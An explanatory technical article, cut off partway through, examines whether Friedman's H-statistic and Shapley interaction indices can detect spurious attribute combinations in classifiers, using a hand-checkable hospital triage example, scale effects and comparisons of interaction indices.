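# Can Shapley interaction indices or Friedman's H-statistic reveal spurious attribute combinations in a classifier?

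## Shortcuts that depend on two attributes, and what counts as an interaction

Classifiers sort cases into categories, usually by giving each category a probability. They learn from labelled examples, and nothing in the procedure makes them use the signs a person would think relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change. One example is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from familiar hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

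An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut scores as well on it as the intended rule would, and different data is needed to expose the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained image models on skin photographs in which a colour calibration patch appeared beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They then pasted patches into test images. One network still had an average accuracy of 84%, but it caught only 37% of the malignant lesions with a patch beside them, compared with 57% of those without one.

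The patch is a single feature, so testing features one at a time has a fair chance of finding it. A shortcut can also consist of two features that matter only together, and a one-at-a-time search may miss or misdescribe it. Friedman's H-statistic and the Shapley interaction indices look suited to detecting such shortcuts because both quantify how far a model's output departs from a sum of separate effects.

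### When only the pair matters

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy shortcut of this kind by training a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location and ignored shape, so it fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the label. Neither vertical nor horizontal position alone helps predict the label, because stars and moons both occur at the top, bottom, left and right. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use the term synergistic information for information that two variables provide only jointly, and compare it to a public and a private key.

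A spurious combination is a set of two or more attributes whose joint presence a model uses although it has no real bearing on the label. For example, a hospital triage classifier might mark scans as urgent or not using inputs that include two yes/no attributes from the scan's record. Attribute A is whether the scan came from a portable machine, and attribute B is whether it came from one particular hospital. If, during the period the training data cover, that hospital used its portable machine almost only for patients too ill to leave their beds, while other hospitals used theirs for all kinds of patients, a portable scan from that hospital would predict urgency very well. It would stop doing so once the hospital bought more portable machines and used them for other patients too.

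Suppose also that the classifier's output is f = 4AB in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), the scale on which logistic models add effects. A real classifier would also use the image, but leaving it out lets a reader check every number by hand. Each attribute is present in half the cases. Let q be the share of cases with both attributes, which is also the share with neither.

| A | B | Share of cases | Log-odds | Probability of "urgent" |
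|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | q | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 − q | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 − q | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | q | 4 | 0.98 |

The correlation between A and B is 4q − 1. At q = 0.25 the two attributes are independent, and at q = 0.45 their correlation is 0.8.

### Interaction as a departure from a sum

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two variables in a function interact if the change in output from altering one depends on the value of the other. Without an interaction, the function is a sum of two parts, one that does not involve the first variable and one that does not involve the second. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates this with house prices. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000, size adds 100,000 and a good location adds 50,000. If the model predicts 300,000 for a big house in a good location, the effects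 add up with no interaction. If it predicts 400,000, the extra 100,000 is the interaction.

For two yes/no attributes the same subtraction gives a formula:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

In the triage example this comes to 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. The definition covers much more than products. Tsang and colleagues (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which adds two numbers and replaces a negative result with zero. It contains no multiplication, but it can't be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, note that the definition of "interaction" is disputed. They adopt Friedman and Popescu's version, which is based on non-additivity, as are Shapley interaction indices and the H-statistic.

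With only two yes/no attributes, an auditor can determine the interaction from four queries. With thirty, there are 435 pairs and more than a billion possible records, and the four-term difference for one pair may change with the values of the other twenty-eight attributes. The auditor therefore has to average in some way, and what they can average over depends on what they have access to.

That access is often limited. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven language models that return probabilities over fixed answers instead of text, partly on clinical triage notes. The audit used methods that need only inputs and outputs because hosted services withhold the weights. On the faster models, an explanation built from 512 altered versions of one input took under a minute. An auditor normally also has a reference sample, say a few thousand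 recent records from the hospital that runs the classifier, but the developer usually keeps the training data. The auditor can therefore see what the model does with a portable scan from the particular hospital, but not how often such scans were urgent in the training data.

Queries and a reference sample are enough to compute partial dependence, the average model output when an analyst sets chosen features to given values and the others keep their values in the data. To find the partial dependence on A at the value 1, the auditor takes the N records in the sample, overwrites A with 1 in every one, leaves everything else alone, queries the model N times and averages the answers. In symbols,

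PD_A(a) = (1/N) Σ f(a, zᵢ),

where zᵢ stands for the other features of record i. Since B is present in half the records, PD_A(1) = 2 and PD_A(0) = 0, and B gives the same figures. The joint partial dependence PD_AB(a, b) is 4ab. A look at PD_A alone would suggest that a portable machine raises the log-odds by 2 at every hospital, when in fact it raises them by 4 at one and by nothing at the others. In the case of the stars and moons the single curves would be less informative still: if the four corners are equally common, a perfect location rule has a flat partial dependence on each coordinate. The H-statistic works from the gap between the joint curve and the two single ones.

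Shapley methods start from a value function instead, written v(S). This is a rule that gives the model's expected output for one particular case when only the features in a set S are known. With S empty, v is an average prediction; with every feature in S, it is the model's actual output. What happens to the unknown features in between is a choice. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three options. An analyst can fix the unknown features at baseline values. A marginal value function fills them in from the data without regard to the known ones,

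v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the partial dependence formula evaluated at the case in hand. A conditional value function fills them in from cases that match the known ones,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

For a patient with a portable scan, the marginal v({A}) is 2 whatever the value of q. The conditional v({A}) is 4 times the probability of B given A, or 8q, which is 2 under independence and 3.6 at a correlation of 0.8. Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is a mistake in itself. The marginal version suits questions about how a particular model behaves, and the conditional version suits those about correlations in the data. An auditor looking for pairs that a classifier uses is asking about the model, which favours the marginal version, although it requires querying the model on records that may never occur.

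Fumagalli and colleagues define the interaction of a pair as the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each one alone. When no other features are known, this is v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅), which is the same four-term difference as before but with averages in place of single outputs. The Shapley interaction index averages such differences over every set of other features that might already be known.

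### The answer depends on the output scale

All of this takes for granted that the output comes in some unit in which effects either add up or do not. Consider a different classifier, with log-odds of −3 + 2A + 2B. Each attribute adds 2 regardless of the other, so the interaction is exactly zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.047 with neither attribute, 0.269 with either one and 0.731 with both. On the probability scale the interaction is therefore

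0.731 − 2(0.269) + 0.047 = 0.241

(from unrounded figures). That is a large departure from additivity, although the same model is additive in log-odds. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same four-term formula for response rates when patients receive two treatments. It also gives a separate definition based on odds ratios, under which this classifier would show no interaction.

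Even the sign of the interaction on the probability scale can depend on the starting point, although the model combines the two attributes in the same way each time. With a starting point of −2 instead of −3, the interaction vanishes. With 0, it becomes −0.280, and A and B look redundant because either one alone raises the probability to 0.88, leaving little room for the other to raise it further. Conversely, a model with probability 0.05 + 0.3A + 0.3B is additive on the probability scale but has an interaction of −1.09 on the log-odds scale.

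Statisticians have long known that an interaction can disappear when the outcome is put on a different scale. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls such interactions removable and simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two variables plus noise. The interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in one on its logarithm. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard survival model that is additive in the logarithm of the risk has interactions when its output is the risk itself or the chance of survival.

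The interaction in f = 4AB is not removable. Three of the function's four outputs are equal and the fourth is higher, and any rescaling that keeps larger outputs larger preserves that pattern. The interaction's size changes from 4 in log-odds to 0.482 in probability, but it cannot disappear or change sign. If two attributes have no effect without each other, an accurate measure will therefore detect their interaction on either scale. This may not hold for pairs whose attributes also have effects of their own.

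It is less clear which scale to prefer. Inglis and colleagues follow a convention of using log-odds for two-class problems. This is useful when probabilities are close to 1. Delaunay points out that losing one of two redundant cues can cut the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. But when Delaunay planted rules in the instructions to triage models and tried to recover them with Shapley interaction indices, log-odds did better only for rules that either of two words could trigger. The probability scale did better for rules that needed both words, which is the form of 4AB. One likely reason is that log-odds magnify tiny differences between probabilities near zero. A move from 0.001 to 0.01 is a change of 2.3 in log-odds, more than half the whole effect in the triage example.

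The result also depends on whether probabilities are averaged before or after conversion to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. For a portable scan from an unknown hospital, f is 0 or 4 with equal chance under independence, so the average log-odds are 2. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. Two auditors could therefore both report results "in log-odds" for the same model and disagree by almost half. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a checklist for reporting the exact output, the reference distribution and the value function. An interaction score is hard to interpret without all three.

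### Use, measurement and spuriousness

An auditor who computes a high interaction score for A and B can conclude that the combination is spurious only if the answer to each of three separate questions is yes.

- Does the model use the pair jointly? This concerns only the function f and a stated scale. For f = 4AB the answer is yes.
- Does the measure estimate that use correctly? A score can be wrong because the reference sample is small, because the attributes are correlated, or because of how the measure scales its result.
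- Is the use spurious? This depends on scans, hospitals and patients, and f contains no information about them.

The literature uses "spurious interaction" for several different faults. Inglis and colleagues use it for high H-values that small fluctuations can produce when the pair has hardly any effect, which is a measurement failure. Friedman and Popescu use it for interactions that are in the model but absent from the target function, the true predictive relationship between inputs and label, and they blame strongly correlated inputs. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) uses it for an interaction that a better choice of scale would remove. The portable-scan pattern fits none of these definitions. The model uses it, no change of scale removes it, and the pair did predict urgency in the training hospitals, so even a perfect model of those data would contain it.

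A better interaction measure could not settle the third question either. The same table of outputs for f = 4AB could belong to a model that predicts lung cancer, where A means "smokes" and B means "worked with asbestos". *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives this pair as an example of a joint causal effect. The table is too crude for real lung cancer risk, but a doctor would not call the combination spurious. Any measure computed from queries and a matching reference sample returns the same number for this model and the original one.

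The training data would not be enough either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a network trained on their stars and moons cannot infer from the training data which solution its designers intended. Halder and colleagues offer a numerical measure of spuriousness for datasets, but using it requires already knowing which features are spurious and which are core. For the triage classifier, that knowledge has to come from outside the training data, perhaps from a radiographer who knows why the hospital brings its portable machine to some beds and not others, or from records of a hospital where portable scans are routine.

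## How Friedman's H-statistic is computed

Friedman and Popescu built the H-statistic entirely from partial dependence functions. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence function equals the sum of their individual ones, apart from a constant. The H-statistic is the share of the joint function's variation that this sum does not explain.

### The statistic for a pair

For two features j and k and a sample of N records, the calculation has five steps.

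1. Compute the two single partial dependence functions and the joint one at the values found in each record.
2. Centre each function by subtracting its average over the records. Call the results F_j, F_k and F_jk.
3. For each record, subtract F_j and F_k from F_jk. The remainder is the residual, the part of the joint function that separate effects leave unexplained.
4. Square the residuals and average them. This average is the interaction energy.
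5. Divide by the average square of F_jk, which is the variance of the joint function.

In symbols,

H²_jk = Σ [F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F_k(xᵢₖ)]² / Σ F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)².

Without the centring, even an additive model would leave a residual. In the classifier with log-odds of −3 + 2A + 2B, the residual would be 1 for every record, because subtracting both curves removes the model's average output twice.

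For the triage classifier f = 4AB at q = 0.25, where the attributes are independent, the joint partial dependence and each single-attribute partial dependence have a mean of 1. Subtracting this mean from each gives the following centred values.

| A | B | F_AB | F_A | F_B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
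| 1 | 1 | +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Every squared residual is 1, so their mean, the numerator, is 1. The denominator is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, so H² is 1/3. Some software reports the square root, which is 0.58 here.

The score is only one third, even though neither attribute does anything without the other, because half the records have attribute B. Switching A on therefore raises the average output by 2, and the H-statistic counts this as a separate effect of A. The rule that distinguishes stars from moons by their corner scores 1 because its single-attribute curves are flat.

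The score also depends on how common the attributes are. If two independent attributes occur in shares p and r of the records and the model is a multiple of AB, the five steps give

H² = (1 − p)(1 − r)/(1 − pr).

H² is 1/3 when each attribute occurs in half the records, 0.82 when each occurs in a tenth, and 0.05 when each occurs in nine tenths. The classifier is the same in all three cases, and only the reference sample differs.

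### One feature against all the others

Friedman and Popescu also define a statistic for whether a feature interacts with anything at all,

H²_j = Σ [F(xᵢ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F_∖j(xᵢ∖ⱼ)]² / Σ F(xᵢ)².

Here F(x) is the centred prediction and F_∖j is the centred partial dependence on every feature except j. They compute this version first, then calculate pairwise values only for the features that stand out.

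The one-against-all statistic can also detect interactions that the pairwise version misses. Suppose the triage classifier adds 4 to the log-odds of a portable scan from the particular hospital by day but subtracts 4 at night, and that half of all scans happen at night regardless of A and B. These effects cancel when averaged over day and night, so the joint partial dependence on A and B is flat and their interaction energy is zero. The one-against-all statistic for A is 1/2 because it starts from individual predictions, where the effects don't cancel. Gao and Sun (2026) warn in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that any pairwise method based on partial dependence can miss such interactions.

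The H-statistic also has a three-way version. It takes the joint function of three features, subtracts the three pairwise functions and adds back the three single-feature functions. As before, the statistic is the mean square of the remainder divided by the variance of the joint function. For A, B and time of day, it is 1/4. Thirty attributes form 4,060 triples, so an auditor would normally reserve this version for features already identified with the one-against-all statistic.

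### How many predictions it takes

Computing one value of a partial dependence function takes N predictions, one for each record that supplies values for the other features. Computing the joint function at N records therefore takes N² predictions for each pair of features, or four million for a sample of 2,000. Inglis and colleagues note that a smaller sample saves time but makes the estimates more variable. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times to check whether the result is stable.

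Software defaults can restrict the search much further. Mayer (2025), in *Interaction Statistics*, documents an R package that by default draws 500 records and computes pairwise values only among the five features with the strongest overall interaction. With thirty attributes, that covers 10 of the 435 pairs. A combination that affects few cases adds little to the overall interaction of either attribute, so one or both could easily fall outside the top five. Even if both were included, a combination found in 1% of records would appear only about five times in the sample.

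Yes/no attributes need far fewer predictions, because the joint function of a pair has only four values. Each pair takes 4N predictions, so 435 pairs and 2,000 records require about 3.5 million. How long that takes depends on the model. Gao and Sun made about 1.7 billion predictions with boosted trees in roughly four minutes on one graphics processor, including the time to train two models. The faster language models in Delaunay's audit handled 512 queries in under a minute, and at that pace 3.5 million could take up to five days.

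For models made of decision trees, specialised algorithms avoid most of this work. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) describes one that processes the reference records only once, rather than once for every evaluation point. In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) adapted it to compute the joint partial dependence of every pair of features, using five values per feature, and compared it with a newer algorithm of their own. On fraud-detection data with 472,432 rows and 397 features, the adapted algorithm took 130 seconds and the newer one took 19. They estimated that scikit-learn, a standard Python library, would take 35 days. Both algorithms need access to the trees, so they are more useful to a developer than to an auditor who can only query the model.

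### Deciding whether a value is large

Fitted models rarely produce an H of exactly zero, and there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. Friedman and Popescu therefore proposed a test that estimates how large H would be if the true relationship contained no interactions.

1. Fit an additive model to the original training data. With tree ensembles, this means allowing each tree only one split.
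2. Keep the inputs as they are and generate new responses from the additive model. For a numerical outcome, add the additive model's own errors in shuffled order. For a yes/no outcome, draw each label at random with the probability that the additive model gives.
3. Train a full model on these artificial data, using the same procedure and settings as for the original model.
4. Compute H for the new model, and repeat from step 2 to obtain a range of values that arise without interactions.

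In their examples, Friedman and Popescu used ten repetitions and subtracted the average of the resulting values from the original H. They then compared the difference with the standard deviation of the ten values. In a model of median house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, they found strong evidence that the number of rooms interacts with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio.

The test requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it does require the labelled training data and the means to retrain the model. An outside auditor of the triage classifier has neither. The developer could run the test, but it would not expose the portable-scan pair, because it is designed to catch interactions that a model picks up from noise. A shortcut is a real pattern in the training data.

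Ten repetitions are also too few for a formal test of many pairs. Gao and Sun note that with B retrained models, a rank-based p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), and correcting for multiple testing requires smaller p-values as the number of pairs grows. They calculate that for three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 features to remain significant after correction, about 63,000 retrained models would be needed, which would take five days on one graphics processor.

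Their own method trains just two models on separate parts of the data and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the first one's residual pattern at a meaningful strength. This requires far less computation, but it still needs the training data, and a shortcut present throughout the dataset would appear in both models.

### The denominator problem

H² is a share, so a small denominator alone can make it large. Gao and Sun show exactly when this distorts a ranking. They compute the joint partial dependence on a product grid, a table with a row for each chosen value of the first feature and a column for each chosen value of the second. Each cell's weight is its row's weight times its column's weight.

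Any such table splits into an overall mean, row effects, column effects and residuals. Row effects average zero, and so do column effects. With product weights, the average of a row effect times a column effect is the product of their two averages, which is also zero. The residuals average zero along every row and column, so their cross-products with the other parts vanish too. The variance of the table is therefore a plain sum of two terms. One is the main-effect energy M, the mean square of the row effects plus that of the column effects. The other is the interaction energy D. It follows that

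H² = D/(M + D).

In the triage example, M is 2 and D is 1, which gives 1/3 again. Friedman and Popescu's original version uses the actual records instead of a grid, and in that version the identity can fail if the two features are correlated. Mayer and *Feature Interaction* both warn that H² can then exceed 1.

Dividing by D turns the formula into H² = 1/(1 + M/D), so only the ratio of the two energies matters. Suppose pair u has more interaction energy than pair v, and both have some. Gao and Sun prove that H² nevertheless ranks v above u if and only if

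M_u/D_u > M_v/D_v.

This condition is easy to meet. If the triage classifier also adds 4 to the log-odds of every portable scan, then f = 4A + 4AB. The interaction energy is still 1, because the new term is a separate effect of A, but M rises from 2 to 10 and H² falls from 1/3 to 1/11. Suppose the classifier also has a term 0.04UV for two unrelated attributes, each independently present in half the cases. This term can move a probability by at most one percentage point, and its interaction energy is 0.0001. But its H² is 1/3, because making a surface a hundred times smaller reduces M and D in the same proportion. H² therefore ranks this negligible pair well above the pair that can change the log-odds by 4.

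Gao and Sun give an example in which a better model does not help. Four features independently take the values −1 and 1 with equal chance, the true function is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, and the fitted model is

10x₁ + x₁x₂ + e·x₃x₄,

where e is a small error that shrinks towards zero as the fit improves. For the true pair, D is 1 and M is 100, so H² is 1/101. For x₃ and x₄, D is e² and M is zero, so H² is 1. This holds for any e other than zero, and the false pair therefore stays on top however close the model gets to the truth. The underlying fault is that H² does not settle on any value as a surface flattens out. A surface with nothing but main effects scores 0 all the way down, and one with nothing but interaction scores 1.

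Models with many irrelevant features are especially prone to this problem, because doubling the number of those features roughly quadruples the number of pairs among them. Simulations with fitted models, covered later, show how often such pairs rank highest.

### Ranking by interaction energy instead

Friedman and Popescu recognised in 2008 that a high H² need not mean an important interaction. For analysts who want only influential interactions, they suggested replacing the denominator with the variance of the model's predictions. Every pair then has the same denominator, so the pairs rank in order of interaction energy.

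Inglis and colleagues drop the denominator and take the square root of the energy, which puts the result in the units of the model's output. Mayer recommends the same. In the triage example, the result is 1 in log-odds. The formula in *Feature Interaction* sums the squared residuals without dividing by the number of records, so with 2,000 records it would give about 45 instead of 1.

Gao and Sun prove that ranking by energy places every interacting pair above every other pair if the estimated surfaces are accurate enough. Let d be the root energy of the weakest true interaction, and let e now stand for the largest root-mean-square error in any pair's estimated surface. Removing main effects cannot make an error larger, so a pair with no true interaction has an estimated root energy of at most e, and a pair with one has at least d − e. The ranking is therefore correct if e is less than half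 of d. Ranking by H² has no such guarantee, as the example with x₃ and x₄ shows.

One disadvantage of dropping the share is that values become harder to compare. The interaction energy of f = 4AB is 1 in log-odds but 0.0145 in probabilities, whereas H² is 1/3 on both scales. *Feature Interaction* lists comparability across models as a strength of H. Analysts can compare energies across models only if the outputs have the same units and a similar spread.

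The energy is also the same for 4AB and 4A + 4AB, since D is 1 for both. A portable scan matters only at one hospital in the first model but at every hospital in the second. An auditor looking for attributes that matter only together would want to tell these models apart, and could use M to do so.

Rare combinations are a more serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts. For f = 4AB with independent attributes, the interaction energy is 16p(1 − p)r(1 − r). If each attribute occurs in a tenth of the records instead of half, the energy drops from 1 to 0.13 while H² rises from 0.33 to 0.82. The effect on a patient with both attributes is 4 in either case. A ranking by energy would put such a pair far down the list, even though the combination might be common at the next hospital to adopt the classifier. An auditor can guard against this by reporting D, M and the share of records that have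 both attributes.

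## How the Shapley interaction indices are computed

Shapley methods start from a single prediction, such as the log-odds of 4 for one patient, and divide it among the features and their combinations, whereas the H-statistic summarises a whole sample. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to share a payoff among players when different groups of players obtain different payoffs. Here the features are the players, and the value function v(S) gives the payoff of each group S.

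### The joint effect of a pair

Two players may earn little separately and a lot together. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, argue that comparing v({i,j}) with v({i}) + v({j}) is not enough to measure this, because the pair may behave differently once other players have joined. For every set S of other players, they therefore calculate the joint effect of i and j beyond their separate effects:

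v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. The Shapley interaction index averages these joint effects. With n features, the weight of each set S is

|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

With thirty attributes, S can have anything from 0 to 28 members. The factorials give each of these 29 sizes 1/29 of the total weight, split equally among the sets of that size. The empty set gets as much weight as all 40 million sets of fourteen attributes combined. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes the same weights as a random process. Attributes i and j are merged into one player, all the players are put in random order, and the joint effect of i and j is measured given the players that come before the merged one.

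The formula for pairs predates its use in machine learning. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal trace it to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and note that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch then extended it to larger groups.

In the triage example, where f = 4AB, the only possible S is the empty set, which has weight 1. The example uses q = 0.25 and the marginal value function, which agrees with the conditional one here because the attributes are independent. For a patient with both attributes, v(∅) = 1, v({A}) = v({B}) = 2 and v({A,B}) = 4, so the index is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. The other cases are calculated the same way. The last two columns give the ordinary Shapley values, explained below.

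| A | B | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A,B}) | Interaction index | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The index is +1 when A and B agree and −1 when they differ. For a patient with both attributes, the four-term difference in the model's raw outputs is 4. The marginal index is only 1 because it compares the patient with the average record, and half of all records already have each attribute. If the auditor sets unknown attributes to 0 instead, the index is 4.

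Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that for a product term c·xᵢxⱼ with independent features, the joint effect is c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the features' averages. If c = 4 and A and B each occur in a tenth of the records, a patient with both has a joint effect of 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.24. The index for such a patient therefore grows as the attributes become rarer, while the interaction energy shrinks.

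At q = 0.25, the four index values equal the residuals in the H-statistic calculation, and their mean square is the interaction energy. They match only because the model has just two features. In the classifier where the pair's effect is +4 by day and −4 at night, the interaction energy of A and B is zero. For a daytime patient with both attributes, the joint effect of A and B is 0 when the time is unknown and 1 when it is known. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley interaction index is 1/2. At night it is −1/2. The index can therefore detect a pair whose effect depends on a third feature, which pairwise H cannot do here.

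Joint effects can still cancel within the index. Suppose the auditor replaces unknown features with fixed values of "not portable, other hospital, day" and explains a night-time portable scan from the particular hospital. The joint effect of A and B is +4 when the time is unknown and −4 when it is known, so the index is 0. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore warn against reading a zero as the absence of any interaction. *How does this interaction affect me?* proposes a detector that squares the joint effects before averaging them, so they cannot cancel. To save computation, the detector uses only two settings for the other features: all at their actual values, and all at the baseline.

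### Why an ordinary Shapley value hides the pair

The Shapley value of a single feature is its average contribution when the features join in random order. With two features, A joins first half the time and second half the time:

φ_A = ½[v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A,B}) − v({B})]

Rearranging the terms gives

φ_A = [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)]

So A and B each get their separate effect plus half of the joint effect. For a patient with both attributes, each Shapley value is 1 + ½ = 1.5. The two values add up to 3, the difference between this patient's log-odds of 4 and the average of 1.

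An additive model with log-odds of −2 + 3A + 3B also gives this patient 4. Its average is also 1, and its Shapley values are again 1.5 and 1.5. A reader cannot tell from these values whether a portable machine matters at every hospital, as in the additive model, or at only one, as in the other model. In the table above, a portable scan from another hospital has a Shapley value of +0.5 for A, even though changing A would not change the prediction for that scan.

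An auditor who compared many patients might notice that A's Shapley value is 1.5 at the particular hospital and 0.5 elsewhere. With thirty attributes, they would still need to find which of the other twenty-nine caused the difference. The shapiq guide *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?* describes the same problem in a model of California house prices. For a house near San Francisco, longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. Once the interaction has its own score, longitude keeps a large individual effect, but latitude has almost none.

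### SHAP interaction values and the factor of one half

The Python package shap reports interactions in a way that preserves this link to Shapley values. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) gives the formula for these SHAP interaction values, each of which is half the Shapley interaction index. The results form a square table in which each pair appears twice, as (A, B) and (B, A), so the two entries add up to the full index. The table for a triage patient with both attributes is as follows.

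| | A | B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to a Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to 3. Each diagonal entry is a feature's Shapley value minus that feature's interactions. Because of the halving, an auditor comparing software may see 0.5 in one package and 1 in another for the same interaction.

### Why there are several indices

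The Shapley value is the only way of scoring single features that meets four conditions. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two games to equal the sum of the scores for each game. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play interchangeable roles. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the payoff. Efficiency requires all scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that these conditions no longer determine a unique index when pairs are scored too, so each index needs a further rule.

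Grabisch and Roubens add what they call a recursive axiom. For a pair, it sets the interaction of i and j equal to the value of i when j is always present, minus the value of i when j is absent. The resulting index does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that all scores sum to the prediction. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already account for the whole prediction, so including the pair scores generally changes the total.

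Fujimoto and colleagues find the recursive axiom technical and "tailor-made". They derive the same index from a condition on groups of features that have no effect until all of them are present. The interaction of such a group must equal the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. This property is appealing in a search for spurious combinations. With unknown attributes set to 0, A and B form such a group, and their score of 4 is the whole effect.

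Dhamdhere and colleagues instead keep efficiency in their Shapley-Taylor index. If an effect needs more features than the largest groups being scored, the index assigns it entirely to those groups. When pairs are the largest groups, a three-way effect goes to the pairs and none of it goes to single features. Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that the Shapley interaction index exaggerates interactions. For example, if the output is 1 when all ten attributes are present and 0 otherwise, that index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9, for a total of 5, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/45, for a total of 1.

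Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley-Taylor rule gives too much weight to the largest groups. Their index, Faith-Shap, keeps the four original conditions. It uses weighted least squares to assign scores to single features and pairs so that the scores within each set S add up as closely as possible to v(S). The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) uses a different method, n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group of features that gets a score. For n = 2, the method keeps each pair's Shapley interaction index and subtracts half of it from the score of each feature in the pair. This restores efficiency, but single features no longer have their ordinary Shapley values. The results equal SHAP interaction values with each pair's two entries added together.

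A three-way AND shows how the indices differ. Its payoff is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so the joint effect of any pair is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it.

- The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally, so each pair gets 1/2.
- The second-order Shapley-Taylor index weights a set S by (2/n) divided by the number of ways to choose |S| features from n − 1. For the set containing the third feature this is (2/3)(1/2), so each pair gets 1/3.
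- For second-order Faith-Shap, let each single feature score a and each pair b. The total must be 1, so 3a + 3b = 1. The sets with one or two members have a payoff of 0 and carry equal weight, so the best fit minimises a² + (2a + b)². The solution is a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

The agreement between 1/2 and 1/2 is a coincidence of having three features, as a four-way AND shows.

| Index | Single feature, three-way AND | Pair, three-way AND | Sum of scores, three-way AND | Pair, four-way AND |
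|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, second order | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, second order | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/10 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

These disagreements are all about how to divide up interactions that involve three or more features. If a model has none, the indices agree on every pair's score. For f = 4AB, they all give +1 or −1. The choice of index matters more when a shortcut needs three attributes, because a report that stops at pairs will split the shortcut's effect across three pairs in amounts that depend on the index.

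### Exact calculation and sampling

Exact calculation requires the payoff of every set of features, and n features form 2ⁿ sets. With the marginal value function, each payoff takes one prediction per reference record, so eight features and 100 reference records require 25,600 predictions. Computing all the pairs for one case this way took Oh between 0.09 and 1.8 seconds, depending on the model. With 100 reference records, thirty features would require more than 100 billion predictions for each patient.

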